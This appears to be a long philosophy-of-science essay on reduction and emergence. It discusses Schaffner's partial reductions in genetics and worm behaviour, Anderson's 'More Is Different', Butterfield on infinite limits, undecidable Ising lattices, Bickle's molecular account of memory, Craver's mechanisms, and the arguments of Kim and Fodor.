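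Schaffner analysed explanations of this sort using two concepts, field elements and the preferred causal model system. The field elements are the wider material that researchers in an area draw on, such as the standard laboratory worm, its known genes and neurons, and rival hypotheses about its behaviour. The preferred causal model system is the small set of causes that researchers select from this material as their explanation. With these concepts, a reader can find the explanation in an ordinary research article without first reconstructing a whole theory. In the study of nociceptive neurons, the preferred model consists of the unpleasant stimuli, the neurons that detect them, the *osm-3* neurons that oppose them, and the effect of each on grouping. Most of the worm's other neurons and genes remain field elements.

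Schaffner found both reductive and non-reductive aspects in the model he examined. It is reductive in that neurons are parts of the worm, proteins such as NPR-1 are parts of neurons, and researchers can change how a worm feeds by interfering with either. But the explanation also mixes levels. It starts with a stimulus in the surroundings, passes through cells, and ends with several whole animals feeding in a group. "Unpleasant" describes a stimulus by its effect on the animal, so chemists could not define the word by listing molecular structures unless they already knew how worms react to them. Researchers know from experiments that swapping valine and phenylalanine changes the behaviour, but nobody has derived grouping from the chemistry of the two amino acids.

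The model is also incomplete in a more ordinary way. In one genetic screen, researchers isolated forty mutations that made strongly social worms more solitary to varying degrees. Other researchers found that worms also clump together when they lose a component of their gap junctions, the channels that directly connect neighbouring cells.

### Mechanisms in place of theories

The worm study explains something without deriving a theory, and Schaffner took a long time to accept that such an explanation might be enough. *What's behind a smile?* (Faucher, 2006), a commentary on Schaffner's paper, describes his 1993 book as comparing the reduction-replacement model with a causal-mechanical model, in which scientists reduce a phenomenon by finding the lower-level mechanism that causes it. Schaffner thought the causal-mechanical model could "not be the whole story", because it hid the points where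 someone has to identify a higher-level thing with a lower-level one. He kept the reduction-replacement model as an ideal and a way of summarising results, but warned readers not to confuse it with how scientists arrive at reductions.

William Wimsatt, another philosopher of biology, suggested in 1976 that Schaffner abandon the older model. Schaffner refused, partly because the defenders of mechanisms had never analysed what a mechanism is. Machamer, Darden and Craver supplied that analysis in 2000. Schaffner later remarked at a conference in Paris that his reduction-replacement model was better suited to fully axiomatised sciences, "of which there do not appear to be any". Faucher takes this to mean that Schaffner had become less optimistic about systematic reduction in biology and medicine, where he now expected reductions to proceed gradually, in one limited area at a time.

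*Reducing the Dauer Larva* denies that a local explanation is a lesser achievement. The dauer is a hardy resting stage that young *C. elegans* can enter when conditions are bad. The paper argues that a biological model covers only the causes researchers have demonstrated, under experimental conditions that others can reproduce, so a molecular model of the same causes under the same conditions is enough for a reduction. This standard is reasonable for a single model, but biologists could meet it for many models without being able to derive Mendel's law.

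### Reducing single cases

Endicott would also count more cases as reductions because he separates types from tokens. A type is a kind of thing or event, and a token is one instance of it. Social feeding is a type. Worms and starlings both feed in groups, but presumably through different molecules, so no single molecular kind matches the type. One clump of worms feeding in one dish on one afternoon is a token, and it consists of particular molecules organised in a particular way.

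Endicott proposes that a theory can be partially reduced token by token, even if its types resist reduction. This account covers theories that scientists can neither reduce as a whole nor replace. Endicott also suggests that token reduction is connected to mechanistic explanation. The philosopher Elliott Sober similarly defends reductionism as a claim about single occurrences but rejects it as a claim about higher-level laws.

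According to Winther, even critics of Schaffner's one-to-one bridge laws accepted token reduction. Token identities also fit Endicott's definition of reduction as unification through identities. But knowing that each clump of worms is made of molecules does not tell biologists which molecules matter or what will happen in the next dish. For that they need generalisations. When de Bono's group destroyed the ASH and ADL neurons, the result supported a claim about social worms of that kind, not only the animals tested. Schaffner's patchy explanations therefore achieve more than token reduction, although they fall well short of reducing a theory.

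### Protein folding

Hüttemann and Love think that reductive explanations can succeed in one respect and fail in another. Their main example is protein folding. A cell builds a protein as a chain of amino acids, which folds into a shape that determines what the protein can do. In 1985 the philosopher Alex Rosenberg argued that the order of the amino acids and their chemical properties fix the shape, so a scientist who knows both can deduce the shape.

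Hüttemann and Love object that Rosenberg conflates a claim about composition, that the amino acids in the chain determine its final shape, with a claim about causation, which concerns how the chain reaches that shape. A scientist might be able to deduce the shape from the sequence without knowing any of the steps in between, or might know many of the steps and still be unable to deduce the shape.

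They propose judging a reductive explanation by whether it stays inside the system (intrinsicality), whether it relies on lower-level properties (fundamentality), and whether it follows a process through time (temporality). Rosenberg conceded that his deduction needs information about the protein's chemical surroundings. Because these are outside the protein, the explanation isn't intrinsic, although it still relies entirely on chemistry. Some proteins also fold properly only with the help of other proteins, called chaperones. A chaperone is outside the protein but inside the cell, so an explanation that mentions one is intrinsic if the system is the cell, but not if it is the protein.

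By these standards, the model of social feeding is not intrinsic to the worm, because the unpleasant stimuli come from outside it, and more data would not change that. The model is only partly fundamental, since it includes whole animals as well as neurons and genes. It does follow a process through time, from stimulus to grouping.

### A gap in knowledge or a permanent limit?

Some reductions are partial only because biologists don't know enough yet, so further research could make them more complete. Schaffner's 2016 book *Behaving* surveyed the genetics of behaviour, including the search for genes that contribute to schizophrenia. David Lahti, who reviewed it for Inference (2018), wrote that genome-wide scans had given unusually clear results for schizophrenia, but nothing close to a causal account of how genes lead to behaviour. Most behavioural traits probably depend on hundreds or thousands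 of genes, most of which have very small effects. Schaffner also noted that the variants found so far account for less of the variation in traits than heritability estimates predict.

Causes in the environment don't rule out a lower-level explanation either, as Schaffner argued in 1994. Faucher agrees, citing the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's hypothesis that some children develop attention deficit hyperactivity disorder because they need more play than they get. If Panksepp is right, researchers could still try to work out, molecule by molecule, how play affects the developing frontal lobe. At most, the case would show what Schaffner calls pragmatic emergence, a limit on what scientists can do in practice. But Faucher adds that researchers would have to study the child's social surroundings, a higher level, before they studied the lower ones. In other cases he sees no need to study lower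 levels. For example, psychologists can explain, without mentioning molecules, why people remember information better as a story than in random order.

Higher-level research can also change what needs explaining. Children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, struggle with spatial tasks, but psychologists thought their ability to recognise faces was intact. Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist, found that these children do better with faces they can identify by a single feature than with those they can identify only by how the features fit together. Their brains had compensated and the ability had developed along a different path, so there was no intact ability for a molecular explanation to account for.

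The obstacle to deriving classical genetics is different, because more molecular knowledge would not remove it. Each new molecular cause of dominance adds to what the word covers, which makes it harder to match the word to a single molecular cause. Whether the sickle variant is recessive depends on which trait is considered, so more chemistry would not settle the question. As long as geneticists keep these concepts, the reduction of their theory is likely to stay partial. Explanations of particular phenomena, such as social feeding in worms, do not face this obstacle, and they are partial mostly because the research is unfinished.

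Even so, Schaffner came to doubt that the lowest level is always the best one to study. Where thousands of genes affect a behaviour, he suggested that researchers study the interactions between whole pathways, much as physicists relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Lahti would explain behaviour at a still higher level, using the theory of evolution. If an environment stays the same for many generations and one behaviour works best in it, natural selection should favour animals that inherit the behaviour over those that have to learn it, because inheritance takes fewer resources and is more reliable. Biologists can make that prediction without knowing which genes are involved.

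## What does Anderson's "More Is Different" show?

Schaffner's difficulties came from biology, which has few exact laws to derive anything from. Physics has many. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepts that the same basic laws govern all the matter we know in any detail, including our minds and bodies, but he denies that even physicists could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He calls the claim he rejects the "constructionist" hypothesis, and he thinks it fails because of scale and complexity.

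Anderson was responding to the physicist Victor Weisskopf's distinction between "intensive" research, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" research, which uses known laws to explain phenomena. Anderson had heard a leading materials scientist cite Weisskopf at a meeting on fundamental problems in the physics of solids and liquids, and urge the audience to accept that few or no such problems remained. Anderson agrees that the sciences form a rough hierarchy, in which the things chemists study obey the laws of physics, and so on up to the social sciences. But he thinks each science needs new concepts and generalisations, and that finding them takes as much creativity as finding the laws below. He accepts that the same basic laws hold at larger scales. Electrodynamics and quantum theory cover nearly everything he discusses.

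### From ammonia to sugar

Anderson's first example is ammonia, which chemists describe as a pyramid with one nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens are positively charged, and this separation of charge gives the molecule an electric dipole moment. This puzzled Anderson as a student because a professor was teaching him that nothing has a dipole moment.

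The professor's theorem applies only to stationary states, states that don't change over time, and the pyramid isn't one. The nitrogen can pass through the triangle of hydrogens by quantum tunnelling, which lets particles cross an energy barrier they don't have the energy to climb. This turns the pyramid inside out about 3 × 10¹⁰ times per second. The stationary state is an equal combination of the pyramid and its mirror image, so the two dipole moments cancel and the state has the same mirror symmetry as the laws of motion.

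Anderson then turns to heavier molecules, starting with phosphine (PH₃), which has phosphorus in place of ammonia's nitrogen and inverts at a tenth of ammonia's rate. Nobody had seen phosphorus trifluoride (PF₃) invert at a measurable rate, although in theory it should do so in a reasonable time. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never inverts. All the sugar molecules that living things make twist in the same direction, whereas sugar from a chemical reaction near equilibrium contains, on average, equal numbers twisting each way. Anderson says that the symmetry of the laws has been broken but not repealed, meaning that the laws still treat the two forms alike even though each molecule stays in one of them.

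Anderson's figure for phosphine is badly wrong. Spectroscopists measure inversion by the small energy gap, or splitting, that tunnelling creates between the two lowest states. A larger splitting means faster inversion. *Perspective* (2013), an article on molecular spectra, gives a splitting of 0.8 cm⁻¹ for ammonia. Multiplying this by the speed of light gives a rate of 2.4 × 10¹⁰ per second, close to his figure for ammonia. For phosphine, Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko (2016), in *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule*, calculated a splitting of at most about 10⁻¹⁰ cm⁻¹, or roughly three inversions per second. Experimenters had by then been looking for the splitting for more than 80 years without finding it.

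Phosphine inverts billions of times more slowly than ammonia, mainly because its energy barrier is about five and a half times as high. The change along Anderson's sequence is therefore much larger than he thought. But ammonia, phosphine and phosphorus trifluoride all have four atoms, so the slowdown among them isn't caused by having more parts. Only the sugar and the crystals that Anderson discusses next are examples of "more" in the sense of his title.

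### How a difference of degree becomes one of kind

A toy calculation shows what happens when the number of parts does matter. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, notes that the splitting falls roughly exponentially as the barrier gets higher or wider. Suppose that a molecule consists of N units that must all switch together, and that each extra unit makes the wait ten times longer. If a single unit switches as often as ammonia does, the typical wait is

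t(N) = (3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds) × 10^(N − 1)

| Number of units | Typical wait before switching |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 billionths of a second |
| 12 | 3 seconds |
| 15 | 56 minutes |
| 20 | 11 years |
| 30 | 100 billion years |

The universe is about 14 billion years old. The factor of ten is arbitrary, but a smaller factor would only increase the number of units needed for the wait to exceed that age. If each unit doubled the wait, 95 units would be enough.

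The same formula covers every row, with no threshold between 12 units and 20. Yet a chemist watching for an afternoon would see the 12-unit molecule switch thousands of times and would probably never see the 20-unit one switch. The chemist would reasonably treat the two forms of the larger molecule as different substances. In some real crystals, the atoms line up so that the whole crystal has a dipole moment, and Anderson points out that the opposite alignment has exactly the same energy. But the crystal is so large that neither heat nor tunnelling could reverse its alignment within the age of the universe.

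This calculation also shows a weakness in using broken symmetry as an argument against constructionism. It starts with a rule for the parts and predicts that large molecules will get stuck in one of two forms, so here the difference in kind follows from the lower-level rule. The rule can't predict which form a given molecule will be stuck in, because that depends on how the molecule formed.

A molecule's surroundings, as well as its size, affect whether it has a definite shape. Ammonia tunnels back and forth freely only in a cold, thin gas. In a warmer or denser gas, McKenzie explains, disturbances from the surroundings destroy the combination of the two forms, a process called decoherence, and each molecule has a definite shape. When the splitting is tiny, even weak disturbances are enough. The explanation of why sugar keeps its handedness therefore includes the molecule's surroundings as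 well as its parts.

### Too hard, unforeseeable or impossible?

When Anderson says we can't rebuild the world from its basic laws, he could mean that the calculations are too hard, that nobody would know what to calculate without first observing the higher level, or that no calculation could succeed even in principle.

Anderson clearly believes that the calculations are too hard, since he expects synthesis (working from the parts to the whole) to be "all but impossible". One of his examples is superconductivity, in which some cold metals lose all electrical resistance. Physicists had every law they needed to explain it 30 years before they did so. But they did succeed, and what counts as too hard changes as methods and computers improve. According to McKenzie, it is now possible to calculate the structure of small molecules from quantum theory while treating electrons and nuclei on an equal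 footing.

Anderson's best evidence supports the claim that nobody would know what to calculate. Until the early 1950s, nuclear physicists thought of the atomic nucleus as a featureless ball. Then they realised that it can be shaped like a football or a plate. They did this without discovering a new law, by asking how a large object of that shape would rotate and vibrate, and recognising an imperfect form of the same pattern in measurements of nuclei. Anderson calls this "simply an inspiration". He also challenges his readers to predict the inversion of ammonia from quantum mechanics without using the idea of a pyramid. These examples show how physicists made their discoveries, but they don't prove that a better physicist, or a powerful enough computer, would have needed the same hints.

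Only one passage in the article suggests that derivation is impossible in principle. A handful of whirling particles has no exact shape, and a nucleus has one only in the limit of infinitely many particles. So Anderson says that someone who started with the basic laws and a computer would have to do "two impossible things", namely solve a problem with infinitely many bodies and then apply the answer to a finite system. He offers no proof of this, and the claim fits poorly with the rest of the article, where he says that he fully accepts reductionism and that physicists now understand broken symmetry in inert matter "at least in principle".

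Later authors have attributed more to the article than it contains. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) credits Anderson with the idea that no computer could work out the lowest-energy state of a spin glass, a kind of disordered magnet. In the 1972 article, he comes closest to this idea when he remarks that glasses still raise "fascinating questions of principle".

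Some philosophers and scientists think that molecular structure can't be derived from quantum theory. The chemist Hans Primas pointed out that all molecules with the same formula have the same Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, even if their atoms are arranged differently. He concluded that the equation doesn't contain a molecule's shape. McKenzie replies that the different arrangements appear in the solutions to the equation, as separate low-energy states. He considers the arguments for impossibility weak, although he accepts that physicists still disagree about how a quantum combination of two shapes becomes one definite shape.

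### Weinberg's arrows of explanation

In a 1995 essay for The New York Review of Books, the particle physicist Steven Weinberg defended grand reductionism, the view that all of nature is the way it is because of simple universal laws, apart from initial conditions and historical accidents. He did not much care about what he called petty reductionism, the doctrine that things behave as they do because of their constituents. That doctrine is true of diamonds, which are hard because carbon atoms fit together neatly. But it doesn't fit Albert Einstein's explanation of Newton's theory of gravity, which used a new principle about space and time rather than smaller parts.

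Weinberg also distinguished reductionism as a view of nature from reductionism as a plan for research. Weather forecasters may do better to think about cold fronts than about molecules, but no law of weather is independent of physics. He imagined a chart on which every scientific principle is a dot, with arrows leading to it from the principles that explain it. If we follow the arrows backwards, he thought, they all seem to come from one source.

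One can hold this view and still reject constructionism. An arrow from quantum theory to superconductivity means that the theory explains superconductivity, even if someone who had only the theory would not have thought of it. Weinberg concedes that people and thunderstorms are too complicated to predict by following their particles. He also accepts that new phenomena emerge in complicated systems, and that these phenomena interest us more than a printout of every particle's motion would.

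The physicists Anderson and Weinberg disagreed about whether the higher sciences have principles of their own. Weinberg wrote that there are no "free-standing" principles of chemistry or psychology, meaning principles that don't need to be explained by lower-level ones. Reviewing Weinberg's essay collection *Facing Up*, Anderson (2002) said he agreed with 99% of Weinberg's opinions but not with this one. He described science as "more web than tree". Broken symmetry, irreversibility and adaptive evolution connect many sciences, and they don't necessarily depend on the details of the underlying physics.

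The toy calculation gives some support to each of them. The exponential slowdown would occur with many kinds of units, so the general pattern doesn't depend on any particular theory of particles, as Anderson says. But whether a real molecule follows the pattern depends on its barrier, which depends on its electrons and nuclei. Weinberg needs only the claim that each instance of a principle has an explanation from below, and none of Anderson's three examples contradicts it. (Deriving irreversibility requires an assumption about how the universe began, but Weinberg makes an exception for initial conditions.)

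Anderson and Weinberg disagreed partly about funding. Both testified to the US Senate about the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress later cancelled. Weinberg thought the search for final laws has a special value that funders should take into account, while Anderson thought research at higher levels can be just as fundamental. Deriving one theory from another could not settle that disagreement.

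### Does an infinite system have to exist?

Anderson's "two impossible things" raise a problem about phase transitions such as boiling, freezing and magnetism, which physicists describe as sharp jumps in some quantity. In statistical mechanics, they calculate such quantities from a sum over all the states the system could be in. Each term varies smoothly with temperature, and adding finitely many smooth terms gives a smooth result. So under very general conditions, the theory allows sharp jumps only in infinite systems, but the water boiling in a kettle has a finite number of molecules.

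Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, argues that emergence and reduction are compatible even here. He defines emergence as behaviour that is new and robust compared with that of the parts, or of smaller systems, and reduction as deduction, roughly in Nagel's sense. The two seem to conflict, because a valid deduction can't add anything to its premises. He reconciles them by letting the number of parts go to infinity and then doing the deduction. The infinite system has a sharp jump that no finite system has, and this jump can be deduced from the theory of the parts together with the limit.

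This doesn't mean that anything infinite exists. Butterfield illustrates the point with a series of functions, one for each whole number N:

- g(x) = −1 when x is below −1/N
- g(x) = Nx when x is between −1/N and 1/N
- g(x) = +1 when x is above 1/N

For N = 10, the graph climbs steadily from −1 to +1 as x goes from −0.1 to 0.1. For N = 1,000,000, the whole climb takes place within a millionth of zero. The graph is unbroken for every finite N, but in the infinite limit it jumps at zero. The graph for a million is already almost the same as the infinite one, and the difference between them seems large only if we ask just whether each graph has a jump.

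A magnet behaves in nearly the same way. In the Ising model, a magnet is a grid of spins that can each point up or down, and neighbouring spins have less energy when they agree. As an outside magnetic field changes direction, the spins flip. The average spin changes gradually when there is only one spin, but as more are added, at temperatures low enough for magnetism, most of the change happens within an ever narrower range of the field. At 10²³ spins, the change would look like a jump, so physicists can use the infinite model, which is convenient and accurate enough.

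The toy molecule fits this account too. It would never switch only if it had infinitely many units, but with 30 it already takes longer than the age of the universe, so we can explain why sugar stays as it is without assuming infinite molecules. Similarly, Anderson says that the nucleus is "merely approaching macroscopic behavior", which is what Butterfield would expect of a finite system. Butterfield later linked this idea to approximate reduction. The theory with the sharp jump may be strictly false of a real magnet, but a closely related theory follows from the theory of the spins.

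Butterfield also endorses the philosopher Paul Mainwood's suggestion that a finite system, such as a kettle of water, undergoes a phase transition if the corresponding infinite system has a sharp one and the finite system is large enough. The phrase "large enough" is vague, but the ordinary word "boil" is vague too.

This is a good answer to the claim that derivation is impossible in principle, at least where such a limit exists. Butterfield admits that most systems don't have a well-defined limit, and he doesn't claim that every emergent behaviour is derivable. He also chooses his limits and quantities knowing which behaviour he wants to recover, just as physicists knew about magnets long before they had the Ising model. So he doesn't rebut Anderson's point that people need to see the higher level to know what to derive.

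### Undecidable magnets

In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) set out to strengthen Anderson's case with a proof. They study infinite Ising lattices in which one block of spins and interactions repeats and an external field fixes the spins along one edge. They ask whether anyone can calculate the large-scale properties of the lattice's lowest-energy state, such as magnetisation.

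The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Gu and colleagues show how to make a lattice simulate any program. They start from cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and update in steps by a fixed rule. Some of these automata can run any program. Gu and colleagues then design blocks of spins whose energy is lowest exactly when the spins on one side are the correct output for the spins on the other. When these blocks fill the lattice, each layer represents one step of the automaton, so the lowest-energy state records the whole computation, with the spins on the fixed edge as its input.

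Finally, they add large "magnifier" blocks, whose spins all become 0 or all become 1 depending on a single cell of the automaton. These blocks dominate the magnetisation, so one can work out from it what proportion of the automaton's cells hold a 1 over all time. For some automata, that proportion depends on what the program does. Anyone who could calculate the magnetisation of every such lattice could therefore also answer questions about programs that no general method can answer.

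This result limits derivation only narrowly. It rules out any single method that works for all of these lattices, but many periodic lattices can still be solved. Gu and colleagues infer that there are particular lattices whose magnetisation nobody can prove, but they designed their blocks for the purpose and consider only the lowest-energy state. They expect the result to extend to higher temperatures but don't prove it. They also speculate that physicists may have no exact formula for the three-dimensional Ising model because none exists.

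The most important restriction is that the lattice is infinite. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that most scientists would regard the behaviour of any finite system with finite energy as computable. They reply that physicists can't understand real materials without ideas such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite systems. This reply is weak if Butterfield is right that an infinite model is useful because large finite systems come close to it, since a computer could in principle simulate those finite systems. If finite lattices don't come close to the infinite one, we can infer little about any real magnet from the infinite lattice's magnetisation.

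Higher-level science wouldn't overcome the limit either. Gu and colleagues suggest that scientists could adopt the undecidable values as axioms, based on experiments or finite simulations, but experimenters can only measure finite samples too. The interactions between the spins still fix which states have the lowest energy, even if nobody can work out what those states look like. So the parts and their organisation do determine the property, but there is a permanent gap in what people can know about it.

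Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf extended this kind of result in 2015 by proving that the spectral gap, the energy difference between a quantum system's lowest state and the next, is undecidable in general. *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) continues that work. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* connects the undecidable properties with NP-complete problems when the lattice is finite. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-complete problems that stays fast as the problem grows, so a computer could solve them but might take impractically long. This supports Anderson's claim that derivations are too hard in practice.

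### Anderson and Schaffner

Anderson and Schaffner both reject the idea that the higher sciences will be absorbed into one basic theory, and neither thinks that living things contain anything beyond ordinary matter. They also agree that explaining a known phenomenon through its parts is worthwhile. Anderson criticises the advice that scientists should each "cultivate our own valley" and not build connections between the sciences. Schaffner's patchy explanations, such as the one for social feeding in worms, are connections of this kind.

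Schaffner and Anderson have different reasons. Schaffner was trying to connect two existing theories, and concepts such as dominance made this difficult. Anderson's examples come from a field where the laws are exact and the concepts often match well. He objects that people who had only the lower-level theory would not have arrived at the higher-level one.

Anderson and Schaffner also seem to disagree about genetics, but they mean different things by "reduction". In 1972 Anderson wrote of "the reduction of genetics to biochemistry and biophysics" as an accomplished fact that had transformed biology. He was using the word loosely, for the discovery of what genes are made of and how they work. Schaffner, who came to regard the reduction as partial, had in mind a derivation, which is much harder to achieve.

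Anderson's argument is also less secure in biology. He speculates that DNA and biological rhythms continue the series of broken symmetries that begins with crystals, but admits there may be "no useful parallel" between complexity in physics and complexity in living things or cultures. Schaffner's case for partial reduction draws directly on biology, so it doesn't depend on this parallel.

Either position could be wrong without the other being wrong. If chemists derived all of classical genetics, Schaffner would be wrong about genetics, but Anderson could point out that the chemists already knew Mendel's law. If a computer given only the laws of quantum mechanics discovered superconductivity, that would count against Anderson's position, but geneticists would still have no single molecular definition of dominance.

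## Does knowing the mechanism make the higher level dispensable?

Scientists who can't derive a whole theory from a more basic one may still find the mechanism behind a particular phenomenon. Some philosophers think scientists can then explain the phenomenon without mentioning anything at a higher level. John Bickle makes this claim about memory, based on experiments on molecules in the brains of mice. Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, argued more generally that higher-level states have no effects of their own unless they are identical to lower-level ones. Carl Craver, Jerry Fodor and James Woodward have defended the higher levels for quite different reasons.

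### From molecules to memories

Short-term memories turn into lasting ones through consolidation, which depends on neurons making new proteins. The protein CREB helps control which genes a neuron switches on. Kandel (2012), in *The molecular biology of memory*, counts two forms of it among six key steps in the molecular account of memory. Bickle (2021), in *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, describes the experiments that established CREB's role. He argues that they explain consolidation directly, with no need to mention the levels between molecules and behaviour.

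Alcino Silva's laboratory tested mice that lacked certain forms of CREB. The mice did as well as normal mice on tests of short-term memory but worse on long-term versions of the same tests. But several chains of chemical reactions can activate CREB, and this result didn't show which of them mattered. Ted Abel and his colleagues then used mice with an extra gene that interrupts one of the chains by keeping an enzyme called PKA inactive. These mice learned to fear a place where they had received a shock and remembered it for a short time, but they did significantly worse than normal mice on the long-term test.

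CREB also affects which neurons store a memory. Sheena Josselyn and her colleagues used a virus to raise CREB levels in about 15% of the neurons in part of the mouse amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. They then taught the mice to associate a tone with a shock. Such a memory normally activates about 25% of the neurons there, and neurons with extra CREB were three to four times as likely as untreated ones to be active when the mice recalled the shock. In a later experiment, the researchers killed the neurons with extra CREB, and the mice permanently lost the memory. Killing a similar number of neurons at random had no effect.

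Bickle calls his view "ruthless reductionism". In each of these experiments, researchers changed something at the molecular or cellular level and measured a change in behaviour. They often also recorded what happened in cells, but Bickle regards this as a step towards their real aim of linking the molecule to memory. He also points to the way they described their results. Silva's team, for example, called CREB a component of memory consolidation rather than of something that neurons or networks do. Bickle claims only that the molecular pathways within and between neurons are enough to explain the behaviour in these experiments. He doesn't deny that neurons and networks exist, or that they help to explain other things.

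The experiments are good evidence that CREB contributes to memory, but weaker evidence that molecules are enough to explain it. Abel's mice had normal long-term memory in another fear-learning task, which depends on the amygdala. His team suggested that the extra gene might be less active there, an explanation that relies on knowing what different brain regions do. Josselyn's group concluded that neurons compete to take part in a memory, and competition is a relation between cells. Bickle could reply that his molecular pathways already include the positions of the molecules and the connections between neurons, but then his explanation contains much of the organisation that his opponents assign to higher levels.

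*Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* applies the distinction between methodological and explanatory reduction to experiments on the physical traces of memories. Researchers who intervene on cells may still believe that a full explanation has to mention structures at a level between cells and brain regions. So the experiments' success doesn't settle which kind of explanation is right.

### Mechanisms within mechanisms

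Craver and William Bechtel, another philosopher of mechanisms, think that Bickle's explanation skips steps. On their account of how a rat finds its way through a water maze, molecules are parts of the mechanism that strengthens the connections between neurons. Those neurons are parts of the mechanism by which the hippocampus forms a map, and the hippocampus is part of the mechanism of navigation. Bechtel warns that researchers who ignore the intermediate steps tend to give too much credit to whichever factor they have studied. He says geneticists made this mistake when they claimed to have explained a trait once they found a gene responsible for it, although other genes and the environment often contributed too.

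In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided the world into six layers, from elementary particles to societies. Each layer had its own science, and lower-level theories were supposed to explain higher-level ones. Povich and Craver replace these layers with a mosaic, in which several fields study the same mechanism with different tools and each field's findings constrain the others. For example, anatomists and electrophysiologists both study cells, so neither field is above the other.

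Craver's test for components, mutual manipulability, shows how fields can cooperate in this way, because it requires experiments on both the part and the whole. *New research tools suggest a "levels-less" image of the behaving organism* (Bickle, De Sousa and Silva, 2022) describes a study of linked memories that includes both kinds of experiment.

In that study, mice explored one chamber and then, five hours later, another. Two days afterwards they received a mild shock in the second chamber. Back in the first chamber, the mice froze in fear as if they had received the shock there. Mice that had explored the two chambers a week apart froze only in the second. The brain seems to link memories formed within a few hours of each other, because some of the same neurons store both.

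A receptor protein called CCR5 closes this window. Learning raised the production of CCR5's messenger RNA in neurons of the mice's hippocampus 6 to 12 hours later, so a change in the whole produced a change in the part. Changing the part also changed the whole, since mice without CCR5 linked memories formed a week apart, and mice whose CCR5 the researchers switched on early with blue light had trouble linking memories formed five hours apart. CCR5 therefore passes Craver's test as a component of the mechanism for linking memories.

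The test doesn't decide between Craver and Bickle, though. CCR5 passes it for the behaviour of the whole mouse, as Bickle would expect, but this doesn't rule out intermediate components. The researchers also imaged more than 300 neurons in each animal and found that mice without CCR5 used overlapping groups of neurons for memories formed further apart in time. The molecular experiments and the brain imaging support each other, much as Craver's mosaic suggests.

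Neither result of Craver's test means that the whole causes its parts to act, or the reverse. Povich and Craver explain this with an example from David Lewis. Saying a whole sentence doesn't cause you to say its first half, because saying the first half is part of saying the sentence. In the same way, the changes in CCR5 are part of what the mouse's brain does when it links memories or keeps them apart. Some philosophers avoid this difficulty by defining a component as something that lies causally between a mechanism's start and its end.

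Bickle and his co-authors want to abandon levels. They picture an animal as molecules inside cells, cells inside circuits and circuits inside the animal, all interacting as one system. They think this lets neuroscientists avoid the dispute about reduction, and they concede that even sophisticated reductionist methods can miss important components of a complex system. But Craver defines levels by the relation between parts and wholes, and their picture keeps that relation. It drops the layer-cake view of levels, which Craver also rejects, but it doesn't settle whether an explanation of linking has to mention the overlap between groups of neurons.

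### Kim's exclusion argument

Bickle's claim is about what scientists need to mention in an explanation. Kim's argument is about whether higher-level states cause anything. Applied to a mouse that freezes because it remembers a shock, it runs as follows:

1. Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The freezing is a physical event, so some state of the mouse's brain is enough to cause it.
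2. Suppose that the memory of the shock also causes the freezing.
3. Suppose too that the memory depends on the brain state but isn't identical to it.
4. An event can't have two separate sufficient causes at the same moment, unless it is a case of overdetermination, as when two bullets hit a victim at once and either would have been fatal.
5. The freezing isn't a case of overdetermination, because the memory and the brain state aren't independent like the two bullets.
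6. Therefore, the memory doesn't cause the freezing, unless it is identical to the brain state after all.

Kim aimed this argument at philosophers who think everything is physical but mental states are distinct from brain states. He thought they had to choose between reducing mental states and admitting that these states cause nothing.

Kim's argument concerns two descriptions of the same thing, such as "the mouse remembers the shock" and a description of the state of its whole brain. It doesn't apply to levels of composition, because a whole and its parts are different things with different powers. Povich and Craver note that Kim accepted that wholes can do things their parts can't. For example, a mouse can run away from a cat, but none of its neurons can.

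Anyone who accepts that the memory is identical to the brain state can avoid the conclusion. On that view, the memory causes the freezing because the brain state does. The memory has the same causal power as the brain state, so it doesn't follow that people should stop talking about memories.

One can also reject step 4. Two bullets are separate causes, and either could have struck without the other. But if the brain state makes up the memory, it seems wrong to count them as rival causes, just as it would be wrong to ask whether a wall or its bricks stopped a ball. Kim would reply that anyone who says this must explain how the memory can be distinct from the brain state without being an additional cause. One answer is that a cause makes a difference to its effect, and many details of the exact brain state make no difference.

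### One kind, many mechanisms

Fodor argued in 1974 that most sciences can't be reduced to physics even if every event they study is physical. One of his examples was Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. People pay with coins, with banknotes or by signing a cheque, and these actions have almost nothing in common physically. A physical definition of "paying" would therefore be a long list of unrelated cases. Physics has no laws about those cases as a group, so nobody could derive an economic law from physics using a bridge law that links "paying" to the list.

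Multiple realizability is the possibility that different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level property. Dominance in genetics, for example, can have different molecular causes, and Povich and Craver add that there are many ways to trap a mouse or produce an electrical signal in a neuron.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that people who make this argument often compare a vague description of the phenomenon with a precise description of the mechanism. If "memory" covers everything from a sea slug's to a person's, it will have many mechanisms. A description of one kind of memory in one species, including the conditions that strengthen or weaken it, might fit only one mechanism. But Povich and Craver doubt that there is always a level of detail that suits both the phenomenon and the mechanism.

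Kim illustrated another objection with jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so we learn little about nephrite by testing jadeite. If the mechanisms behind a higher-level kind have nothing in common, Kim thought, we shouldn't expect reliable laws about that kind either. And if each mechanism can be reduced separately, scientists could replace one general reduction with many local ones. Fodor's defenders can reply that laws such as Gresham's seem to hold across very different kinds of money. People can use such a law without knowing why it holds, but it would be surprising if there were no explanation.

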